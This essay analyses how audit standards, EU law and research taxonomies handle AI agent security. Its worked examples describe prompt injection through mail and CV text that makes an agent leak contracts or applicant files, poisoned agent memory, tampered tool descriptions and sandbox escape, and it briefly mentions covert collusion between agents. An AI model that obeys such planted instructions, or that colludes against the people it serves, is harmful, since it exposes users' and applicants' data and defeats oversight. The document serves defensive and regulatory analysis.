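The White House has created a separate demand for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *What's In A Name?*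 (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September.

The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. In January an auditor can confirm that a safety team exists and that the company follows its own written policies. The auditor needs an outside measure to judge whether those policies are good enough, but the available ones only partly fit the task.

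The AI Controls Matrix is ready and includes audit procedures. Its controls on access, model weights and incident response would suit an AI developer. But the matrix grew out of cloud security, and many of its controls cover matters such as backups and data centres. A company could do well on these while its models evade their monitors. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA address agents that break their operators' rules, which is closer to the danger that makes these six companies unusual. They are written as advice, though, so an auditor would first have to turn them into pass-or-fail requirements.

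The Cloud Security Alliance is preparing an annex to the matrix for such cases. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reports that it will cover loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), the alliance planned to develop ways of validating the controls between October and December 2026, then train assessors and run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027, with public registry entries to follow in the second half. Auditors hired by the White House deadline would therefore start before the alliance had trained anyone to use the annex. The Pentagon's assessment framework is also not due until June 2027.

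If the six auditors choose different measures in the meantime, their reports won't be comparable. One might find no serious problems after checking 247 controls, while another might find several after testing whether agents can escape from a sandbox. The minimum standards could solve this by naming a common list of controls, and whoever writes that list would then influence what the six companies build and record.

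### What a coverage figure counts

Buyers who have to deal with several lists often see figures for how much of one list another document or product covers. Bregkou compares the matrix with five other frameworks. Each row of the table covers one framework and groups the same 247 controls by how well that framework matches them.

| Framework | Full match | Partial match | No match | Alliance's rating |
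|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German government catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its supplement on generative AI | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

Of the alliance's controls, 85 have no counterpart in the AI Act, but these figures don't count the Act's duties that have no counterpart in the matrix. A supplier needs that count to know how much legal work remains after it has put every control in place.

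The ratings also involve judgement. AIUC-1 gets a "High" although it has no match for 42% of the controls, a larger share than the AI Act lacks. Bregkou explains that 97 of its 104 gaps are matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. Without those 97, it fully matches 47% of the remaining controls and lacks only 5%. Excluding all of the AI Act's gaps in the same way raises its full matches from 20% to only 31%, so the order of the ratings seems reasonable. But one of AIUC-1's seven remaining gaps is AIS-15, the control on prompt differentiation, and a buyer worried about the contract theft would learn more from that entry than from the rating.

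Vendors can choose which requirements count toward their coverage figures. KYE Protocol's *CSA AI Controls Matrix (AICM)*, a page about KYE's system for recording how controls work at the moment an AI system acts, reports 79% coverage. This means the product enforces 11 of the 14 requirements that KYE selected as relevant to it. The page explains this, but it also describes the matrix as having 243 controls, the number in the matrix's first version. A buyer who took 79% as a share of all 243 would expect the product to handle about 192.

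*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a research paper on guardrails from the AI Security Lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, gives a more careful account of what it leaves out. It presents models that check text going into or out of an agent and flag attacks. The lab compared its taxonomy of 185 kinds of attack with three OWASP documents. The taxonomy covers 8 of the 10 risks for language-model applications, 8 of the 17 threats in OWASP's guide to agents, and 6 of the 10 risks for agentic applications.

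The gaps follow from the guardrail's design. It checks one user request or one model response at a time, with no memory of earlier steps, which makes it quick and easy to add to an existing system but unable to detect an error that spreads through several agents. It also doesn't cover matters such as audit logs, sandboxing and supplier integrity, because these are properties of the whole system and can't be judged from a single message. Ant Group also excludes misinformation caused by a model's false statements, which it treats as a weakness in the model's abilities. These exclusions are reasonable for a text filter, and they explain why coverage is lowest for the guide to agents, where many threats depend on several steps or components.

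Even a covered item may not stop a particular attack. In the contract theft, the employee's request for a summary is harmless. The guardrail is supposed to catch attacks from outside documents by reading the model's response, but it checks responses only for dangerous commands or code and for leaked credentials such as passwords and keys. A request to mail a supplier contract seems to fit neither category. The guardrail would be more likely to catch the attack if the company also ran it on incoming mail.

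The lab did test its guardrail on injected instructions from other researchers' benchmarks, and its largest model reached an F1 score of 91.29% on the combined set. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. However, the lab extracted each malicious instruction from the surrounding text and presented it as a separate request, and an instruction hidden in a long invoice may be harder to recognise. The result is still more useful than "8 of 10" because it measures what the guardrail detects rather than how many headings it addresses.

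### Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK

For years, makers of older security products have advertised their coverage of attack techniques, usually those in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave. It divides attackers' aims into tactics, such as stealing passwords, and lists techniques for achieving each one. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue applies the same approach to attacks on AI systems.

Apurva Virkud and colleagues examined what such coverage means in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper. Endpoint detection products watch laptops and servers for signs of intrusion, using rules that their makers label with ATT&CK techniques. The paper compared the labelled rules of three commercial products, from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with those in Sigma, a collection written by volunteers.

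Virkud and colleagues found that many techniques cannot be turned into detection rules. For example, registering a web address before an attack leaves no trace on the victim's computers. Full coverage is therefore unrealistic, and a vendor that claims it may have applied some labels too loosely. They then examined 37 specific threats for which at least two products had rules, and found that the products did not label the same threat consistently. Two products with rules labeled as the same technique could therefore detect different attacks, or they could detect the same attack under different labels.

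The same could happen with OWASP's agent list. Two vendors could both claim to cover goal hijack (ASI01), one because its filter recognises common phrases in hostile mail and the other because its software blocks attachments to unknown addresses. Only the second product would stop a thief who rewords the instruction. A buyer could tell them apart by testing both with the same attacks and recording which contracts leave the company.

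### Vendors with their own taxonomies

Some vendors write the categories themselves. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. Cisco sells security products, and its report recommends using the taxonomy for testing, monitoring and deciding where to spend money.

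Chang and colleagues argue that existing lists each cover only part of the problem. In their example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a content filter and extract private training data in the same attack. A company with separate lists for harmful content and security could give the two halves to different teams, and neither would see the whole attack. This is a good reason to connect the lists. Cisco's combined list also covers images, audio and the suppliers of models and tools.

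The report's comparison of Cisco's framework with its rivals is weaker evidence. It rates five sets of frameworks on seven dimensions, and Cisco's gets a "Yes" on all seven, while ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy and the OWASP lists get one each. Several of the dimensions, including content safety, the system's life cycle and multiple agents, are also principles that Cisco's team used to design its framework. NIST might have chosen to rate frameworks on how they define what the attacker knows, and OWASP's volunteers on how many practitioners took part.

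Another list also adds another set of codes. Cisco places direct prompt injection (AITech-1.1) under the objective of goal hijacking (OB-001). Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique can serve several objectives, but its code identifies only one. A buyer whose contract cites OWASP's ASI01 would have to work out whether a test report organised by Cisco's codes satisfies that requirement.

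The usual solution to this problem is a mapping, which can save a good deal of work. Comparing six frameworks with one another takes 15 comparisons, but if one of the six is the AI Controls Matrix and the others all map to it, five are enough. Boland made the same argument for standard network interfaces. Bregkou points out that a company already using the alliance's cloud controls can extend them to AI without starting again. A company with an ISO 42001 certificate could reuse much of its evidence for the 145 fully matched controls. Buyers can also compare suppliers more easily when they have all answered the same 320 questions.

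The savings shrink when the matches are partial. Suppose a control on agents' permissions partly matches ISO 42001 because both require a written policy, and partly matches the AI Act because both require a person to supervise the system. A supplier might follow the two mappings and present its ISO certificate as evidence for the Act. The certificate would prove that the policy exists, but not that anyone supervises the system. Somebody still has to read both requirements, and read them again whenever either document changes. The alliance's mapping to AIUC-1, for instance, applies to the version from the second quarter of 2026.

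## The EU AI Act and its cybersecurity standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems by use and AI models by capability, and assigns duties by role. A large company that breaks the Act's security rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, whereas a supplier that falls short of the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix may lose a contract.

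### Use, capability and role

The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure from some others and leaves most alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include hiring, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example.

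A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models inside most agents. Developers must document these models, and they have further duties for the most capable ones, which are designated as having "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it receives that designation.

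Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work and has fewer duties.

Summarising mail is not on the high-risk list, so the Act's cybersecurity requirements would not normally cover the theft of a contract through the office assistant. They would apply if the provider intended the same assistant to rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including advertising. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not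 enough if the advertising promotes the assistant for hiring. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act. Its preamble attributes part of the burden on companies to late standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates that now apply.

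| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, at first without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban covering AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring |
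| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

A company that sells a hiring agent today therefore has about a year before it must meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Act also exempts most systems on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines, written before the amendment was final, put that date at 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model would count as a significant change.

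Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment allowed more time but changed little of substance, and complains that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

### Five named attacks

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then lists AI-specific problems that providers must address "where appropriate":

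- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or inputs designed to make the model commit a mistake;
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data from a model;
- model flaws.

The Commission's 2021 proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Legislators added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks before the Act passed. All five concern the model, its training, or its inputs and outputs, and none covers tools, permissions or saved notes. NIST's attack taxonomy uses many of the same terms, but that alone does not show influence.

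Several things could go wrong when a retailer builds an agent to screen job applications. Suppose the retailer rents a general-purpose model, connects it to another firm's tool server, which schedules interviews and sends messages, and gives it access to the retailer's files on applicants.

| What happens | How it fits Article 15 |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV makes the agent rank that applicant first | An input designed to cause a mistake, if "mistake" includes obeying the wrong person |
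| Hidden text makes the agent send other applicants' files to a stranger | The general duty of resilience; perhaps also a confidentiality attack |
| An attacker plants a false note in the agent's memory | The general duty, but not data poisoning, because nobody has changed the training data |
| The tool server's operator changes a tool's description so that the agent sends it extra data | The general duty, if an approved supplier that exceeds its permission counts as "unauthorised" |
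| With no attacker involved, the agent rejects every applicant by mistake | Not a cybersecurity failure, but the Act's rules on errors and human oversight apply |

Article 15 almost certainly covers prompt injection, because its list of attacks is not exhaustive and its general duty fits well. A provider could argue that a model which follows a clear instruction has made no mistake, but the provider would still have to explain why a stranger could alter the system's output.

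Tool misuse falls under the cybersecurity duty only when an attacker causes it. Otherwise, it falls under another part of Article 15, which requires resilience to errors, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. The US agencies' definition of a control incident similarly distinguishes hijacked agents from misbehaving ones.

The Act's list, though incomplete, has shaped the standard that providers are likely to follow. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard known as prEN 18282, copies the list almost word for word into its scope. Its chapter on security measures has a section for each of the five problems, with subheadings on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Threats to generative AI share one further section of about a page, without those subheadings.

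The committee has nevertheless brought the vocabulary up to date. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, and its definition of indirect injection fits the hidden text in the CV exactly. It also widens the definition of data poisoning to include data that a system retrieves while in use, which could cover the false note in the agent's memory. But it defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which describes an altered photograph better than a hidden sentence, so a provider that reads only that section could miss the CV attack.

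### From a request to a presumption

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the details that Article 15 leaves out, such as which tests a provider should run. A standard gains legal effect in several steps.

1. The Commission requests it. It asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025.
2. A joint technical committee writes a draft. An annex matches its clauses to the legal requirements it is supposed to cover.
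3. National standards bodies comment and vote in a public enquiry. For prEN 18282, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry, gives 15 July 2026 as the closing date for comments.
4. A formal vote normally follows. Under an exceptional measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced for AI standards, they can skip this vote if the enquiry is positive. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version.
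5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A provider that follows the cited standard, and keeps evidence of doing so, gets the presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still challenge it.

For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and can declare that the agent complies without having an outside body test it. The standard's precision therefore matters a great deal.

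The European Parliament reports that one standard for the Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and that the rest were still in development. Following prEN 18282 therefore does not yet give a presumption of conformity. If it is published without a formal vote, a national body's objection to the short section on generative AI might not be addressed until the next edition, while providers rely on the first.

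Even a finished prEN 18282 would leave room for judgement. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This option suits prompt injection, which David C thinks nobody can fully prevent. The retailer could explain that it can't make the model ignore hidden instructions and has restricted the agent's tools instead. The draft also covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional security to other standards, and an assessor might put the tool server's permissions in either category.

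### ETSI's life cycle

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is already available. It divides its 13 principles among five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles | One duty, applied to the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | Assess the AI-specific risks of the outside tool server |
| Secure development | 5–9 | Evaluate the rented model again before using it |
| Secure deployment | 10 | Tell recruiters about the agent's limits and likely failures |
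| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | Log what the agent and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13 | Dispose of the data and model properly |

This structure helps a company decide who should act and when, while prEN 18282 is organised by what an attacker does. ETSI also requires a developer that can't resolve a security threat to tell the system operator, who must then tell the users. The model's developer would therefore have to warn the retailer about prompt injection, and the retailer would have to warn its recruiters.

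In the introduction to its standard, ETSI names indirect prompt injection as a risk that distinguishes AI from traditional software. Because the standard is not harmonised under the AI Act, a retailer that used it as evidence under Article 15 would itself have to show how each provision meets the legal requirement.

### Overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must assess security risks, limit the ways attackers can get in and supply security updates. The law set 11 September 2026 as the date when manufacturers must start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. It set 11 December 2027 as the start date for most other duties, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring systems begin.

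A vendor that sells a hiring agent as a software product may have to comply with both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act reduces the duplication. A high-risk AI product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The vendor usually follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws. It must still address AI-specific attacks, but it can cover them in the same file as passwords and updates. The draft standard prEN 18282 also connects the two laws by adapting the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of cybersecurity risk.

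Prompt injection could make it hard for vendors to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If no model can reliably separate instructions from data, every agent that reads outside text has a known weakness. But under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. A vendor could argue that an injected instruction is of little use to an attacker when the agent can't send files outside the company. Vendors would therefore have a strong reason to restrict an agent's permissions before selling it.

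The retailer's agent differs because the retailer built it for its own use and does not sell it. The Cyber Resilience Act would apply to software products the retailer buys as components, but not to the agent as a whole. If the tool server is purely a hosted service, the Act may not cover it either.

### Who must secure the hiring agent

Under the AI Act, the retailer is the provider because it puts the agent into service under its own name, and it is also the deployer.

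| Party | Main security-related duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Model's provider | Document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. If it has systemic risk, also test it against attacks, reduce those risks, and protect the model and its infrastructure |
| Tool server's operator | Agree in writing what information, access and help the retailer needs to comply. This does not apply to tools published under a free and open-source licence |
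| Retailer as provider | Make the complete agent meet Article 15, manage its risks, enable logging and human oversight, and assess its conformity |
| Retailer as deployer | Follow the instructions for use, appoint competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months |

If text hidden in an applicant's file makes the agent send the shortlist to a stranger, the model's provider may have met its duty by documenting that the model sometimes follows instructions in files. The tool server received an authorised request and delivered the message. The retailer connected the model to the tool server and gave the agent access to the files, so it is responsible for the combination. Contracts may let the retailer recover some of its losses from a supplier, but it can't defend itself to a regulator by blaming the model.

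To protect the agent, the retailer could require a recruiter to approve messages to new addresses, deny the agent access to other applicants' files while it reads a CV, or keep the original CV from the model. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system for checking the identity of credit customers in which separate software extracts only the required fields from each document. The model never reads the rest, although an attacker can still put an instruction into one of those fields. Using this method for CVs would block much of the hidden text, but the agent would also lose information that doesn't fit into a form.

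The retailer's responsibility is harder to fulfil when someone else changes a component. If the server's operator rewrites a tool's description after the conformity assessment, the agent may behave differently. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. The new description could qualify, but the retailer may not know about it. The retailer should require notice of changes in its written agreement with the operator and have its software reject an altered description until someone has reviewed it. The software check matters more for an open-source tool, because there may be no agreement.

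The duties move if the retailer buys a finished assistant instead.

- If the vendor sells it for hiring, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is only the deployer.
- If the vendor consistently excludes hiring and the retailer uses it for that anyway, the retailer takes on the provider's duties. A vendor that clearly ruled out such a change does not have to hand over its documentation, so the retailer may have to prove the security of a product it knows little about.
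- If the vendor advertises it for almost everything, the draft guidelines would probably make the vendor the provider of a high-risk system, whether it wanted that or not.

The retailer probably could not avoid these duties by splitting the work among several agents. The draft guidelines also address complex and interconnected systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

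### Whether agents need their own rules

The European Commission thinks the Act's existing definitions are enough to cover AI agents, though it acknowledges that the Act does not define "AI agent" and that people use the term inconsistently. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has asked for bids to help it evaluate agents' safety and security.

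A law with general wording covers new kinds of systems that a list of technologies would miss. The AI Act already requires human oversight that increases with a system's autonomy and logging that makes its operation traceable, and both duties apply to agents without naming them. US bank supervisors took the opposite approach in April 2026, when they revised their guidance on managing model risk. Guda and colleagues report that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

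Guda and colleagues' experience supports such duties. Internal audit, rather than attack tests, revealed some of the most consequential failures in their system. An outdated policy in the agent's document store caused it to ask customers for checks they no longer needed, and the logs of tool calls could not be matched to the decisions those calls had influenced. Neither problem is an attack, so Article 15's list would not have helped, but a requirement for traceable logs could. This evidence comes from one deployment and was reported by people who worked on it.

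The same paper also gives a reason not to rely on general wording. Guda and colleagues find that regulatory frameworks are poorly connected to research on how agents fail, so a company can know its legal duties without knowing which weaknesses to look for. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly criticizes taxonomies that sort threats by attack type because they don't show a designer which component is vulnerable or where to put a control. Chu is writing about security research, but the criticism also fits Article 15's list and the chapters of prEN 18282.

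The two positions are compatible, since a law can be broad enough to cover agents while its standard is too vague to secure them. Amending the Act to name prompt injection would add little, because the general duty already covers it. A section in prEN 18282 on tools and permissions, with a test of the complete agent, would be more useful. An assessor could put hidden instructions into a set of CVs, run the agent with its real permissions and check whether any applicant's file leaves the company.

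## Which parts of an agent researchers study

A committee that wants to add a test of the complete agent to prEN 18282 will probably borrow one from published research, so the standard can end up with the same gaps as the research. Chu, who criticised taxonomies for ignoring an agent's components, also counted the papers on each component. For this count, Chu sorted 116 papers using Chu's own taxonomy, the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM), which classifies them by the layer of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to do harm.

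### Seven layers and four time spans

LASM has seven layers, as MAESTRO does, but it separates the model from the plans the model makes and has no layer for hosting alone. It also divides attacks by the time between the moment an attacker plants something and the moment it does harm:

- T1: the harm follows within a single run of the model.
- T2: the attacker's text stays in the conversation and does harm before the session ends.
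- T3: the text enters the agent's memory in one session and does harm in a later one. The slower contract theft, in which the office assistant saves a false note about where to send copies, belongs here.
- T4: sessions set no limit. Someone may have hidden a trigger in the model during training, which can wait through thousands of sessions, or the agent's behaviour may drift gradually without any planted text.

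Chu searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026, found 1,634 records and kept 116 papers. Chu placed each paper by asking the same questions about its main contribution. For example, a paper belongs to the memory layer if something written at one step takes effect when the agent reads it later, and to the coordination layer if the attack needs at least two agents. Some papers went into several cells of the table, which gave 144 assignments. A dagger marks the cells for which Chu found no published defence.

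| Layer | Part of the office assistant | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The language model and its safety training | 13 | 9† | 4† | 6† | 32 |
| 2. Cognitive | The plan it makes for a task | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| 3. Memory | Saved notes and retrieved files | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
| 4. Tool execution | Mail reader, file search and sending tool | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3† | 27 |
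| 5. Coordination | Messages to and from the supplier's agent | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1† | 15 |
| 6. Ecosystem | Tools, software packages and models from outside | 8 | 3 | 1† | 0† | 12 |
| 7. Governance | Logs, and who answers for the assistant's actions | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | | 63 | 42 | 21 | 18 | 144 |

Chu's main finding is that the six cells where layers 5 to 7 meet T3 and T4 hold 9 of the 144 assignments, or 6.3%. If the assignments were spread evenly over all 28 cells, these six would hold about 31.

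The row and column totals explain almost all of that shortfall. Layers 5 to 7 have only 38 assignments over all time spans, and T3 and T4 have only 39 over all layers. If the layer of a paper had nothing to do with its time span, the six cells would hold about

38 × 39 / 144 ≈ 10.3

assignments, very close to the actual 9. Researchers therefore do not seem to avoid slow attacks on the upper layers in particular. They publish less about the upper layers and less about slow attacks, and the six cells are where both shortages apply.

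### How firm the counts are

Chu coded all the papers alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have chosen the same cells. Reviewers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of papers on which two coders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% and chance would produce 20%, kappa is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers, reports values of 0.88 and 0.93. High agreement would not prove that LASM's layers are the right ones, but it would show that other people can apply them.

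Chu did test the result in other ways. Recoding the eight most doubtful papers changed the total for the six cells by at most two. The share stayed below 9% when Chu dropped papers or moved assignments at random. These tests deal with random mistakes, and Chu acknowledges that they cannot reveal a consistent bias. Chu's rule for ambiguous papers probably introduced such a bias, because it assigned them to the lower layer and the shorter time span, and so moved them away from the six cells that turned out to be nearly empty.

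An exception for recent papers had the opposite effect, making the gap look smaller. Chu required at least 20 citations for most preprints up to 2024, but many newer papers had not had time to collect them. Of the 44 papers from January 2025 onwards, 18 met the threshold, and Chu admitted the other 26 because they addressed layers or time spans with few papers. Leaving those 26 out would lower the count in each sparse cell by at most two. The exception also makes trends hard to read. The cell for memory and later sessions grew from three papers to six in the second round of searching, but Chu was looking for papers to fill gaps.

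The claim that the six cells contain the most severe threats has much weaker support. Chu gives no severity scores or damage figures, and names three examples: covert collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory, and misaligned agents. Memory is layer 3, which is outside the six cells. Chu's list of open problems puts detecting covert collusion under T1 and T2, which are also outside the six cells. Without a measure of severity, the "inverse correlation" Chu reports between research effort and severity depends on Chu's opinion of which threats are most severe.

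Chu identified the seven undefended cells by listing 15 classes of defence and marking the cells that each is claimed to cover. Chu concludes that defence research follows attack research and stops where attack research stops. However, only three of the seven cells are among the six sparse cells. Three of the seven are in the foundation layer, which has more papers than any other layer, and one of those three contains nine papers.

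A cell can also be empty because of how Chu labelled a defence. Tools that examine a model's internal workings might find a hidden trigger, but Chu assigns them to the cognitive and governance layers, so they don't count as defences for the foundation layer. Companies may also use defences they have never published.

Other reviews suggest that the upper layers are less neglected than Chu's 38 assignments imply. *SoK* (2026), a September review of security in multi-agent systems, lists 82 relevant works in addition to its main set, whereas Chu has 15 assignments for coordination. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) finds that many safeguards agents need, such as software signing and sandboxing, already exist in neighbouring fields, but that developers have not systematically built them into agent platforms. Chu searched for terms such as "AI agent" and excluded papers without a connection to agents,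 so a paper on signing software packages would not appear in the ecosystem layer even if its method protected agents.

### What the proof proves

Chu supports the layers with a proposition about defences. Let Xᵢ be the data at layer i, such as the text that a tool returns. A defence is "pure" if it decides whether to raise an alarm from Xᵢ alone, by a fixed rule f. An attack is localised at another layer, j, if it changes Xⱼ and leaves the probability distribution of every other layer's data as it was. Then

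P(f(Xᵢ) raises an alarm, given the attack) = P(f(Xᵢ) raises an alarm, given no attack).

Because the attack is localised at layer j, Xᵢ has the same distribution with and without it. The rule f is also the same, so the defence raises an alarm equally often in both cases and cannot detect the attack.

In the main text, Chu derives the first of these lines from the assumption that the layers have disjoint representations, meaning that no two layers share any data. This is not quite enough, because a change in one layer's data can still cause a change in another's. The appendix therefore assumes outright that the other layers' data stay the same. With that assumption the proposition is correct, but it adds little to its premises, because a defence that reads only one kind of data cannot detect an attack that never affects that data.

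The slower contract theft does not fit these premises. The mail reader returns the stranger's text as a tool result (layer 4). The software saves it as a note (layer 3). The next day the note enters the prompt, and the model builds the outside address into its plan (layer 2). Chu argues that the layers' data differ in kind, because tools return structured text while memory uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning for searching. But the assistant's memory must also keep the words so that the model can read the note. A filter for unfamiliar addresses could find the same address in the tool result, the note and the plan.

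*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes the same movement in attacks on retrieval, where an agent combines poisoned knowledge with a harmless prompt and produces a dangerous plan. The paper recommends treating every memory store as a trust boundary. In discussing an example, Chu also concedes that the attack surfaces of memory and tools are "not orthogonal".

Suppose instead that an intruder edits the saved notes directly. A filter on incoming mail is now useless, as the proposition implies. But the intruder can steal the contract only if the assistant calls the sending tool with the intruder's address, and a rule on that tool can block the call. The attack therefore changes the data at layer 4 and is not localised in memory. A planted note does no harm unless it changes a plan, an answer or a tool call. The proposition describes the period before an attack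 takes effect, when only the saved notes have changed.

The assumption that a defence reads only one layer is also doubtful, although Chu writes that most deployed defences do. A filter on the office assistant's prompt reads text from several layers at once, and the guardian in OWASP's Agent Control Standard could also draw on several. Five of Chu's 15 classes of defence protect two layers each.

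Chu states that the proposition does not apply to defences that read several layers or to attacks that span them, yet it is still the formal reason given for defending every layer separately. Several defences are sensible because any one of them can fail, but the proposition does not show that a company needs seven. Saltzer and his co-authors' end-to-end argument suggests a simpler place to start. A check on outgoing messages can stop the theft wherever the instruction entered, much as a final checksum catches an error wherever it arose.

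### One label, several defences

Chu gives a more practical reason to sort attacks by layer. If two attacks have the same OWASP label but need different defences, a designer who relies on the label may choose the wrong control. Chu compares five attacks, including two pairs that share a label.

| Shared label | Attack | Layer | Defence that Chu recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01, prompt injection | A specially computed string of characters makes a model break its rules | Foundation | Train the model on such strings |
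| LLM01, prompt injection | One compromised agent passes a harmful instruction to others | Coordination | Authenticate agents and use different models for them |
| LLM07, insecure plugin design | A malicious tool secretly copies outgoing mail to an attacker | Ecosystem | Check the tool against an approved record before loading it |
| LLM07, insecure plugin design | Text in project files makes a coding assistant run commands | Tool execution | Run tools in a sandbox and mark their output as untrusted |

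The LLM07 pair depends on OWASP's 2023 list, although Chu's bibliography cites the 2025 edition, which has no such entry. Under the newer lists, the malicious tool would probably count as a supply chain risk and the coding assistant's failure as prompt injection, so the two would have different labels. The LLM01 pair is better evidence because that code has kept its meaning, though Chu chose the closest label where OWASP did not mention an attack.

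Sorting by layer can cause the same problem. Layer 4 includes both hidden instructions in a tool's output and agents that gradually collect more permissions than a task needs. Marking the output as untrusted helps with the hidden instructions, but it would not stop an agent from combining permissions it holds legitimately. The layer also covers agents that break into other people's software on an operator's orders. These attacks need not come from treating tool output as trustworthy, although Chu argues that every attack at layer 4 does.

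Chu's table shows only that one person can assign different defences to attacks with the same label. For a fairer comparison, researchers could ask teams of designers to secure the same agent, some using OWASP's lists and others using LASM, and then attack each team's version.

### A second survey

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) presents a different taxonomy, based on 66 studies. It classifies each threat along four dimensions: the part of the system affected, the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it. A threat can have several labels in each dimension.

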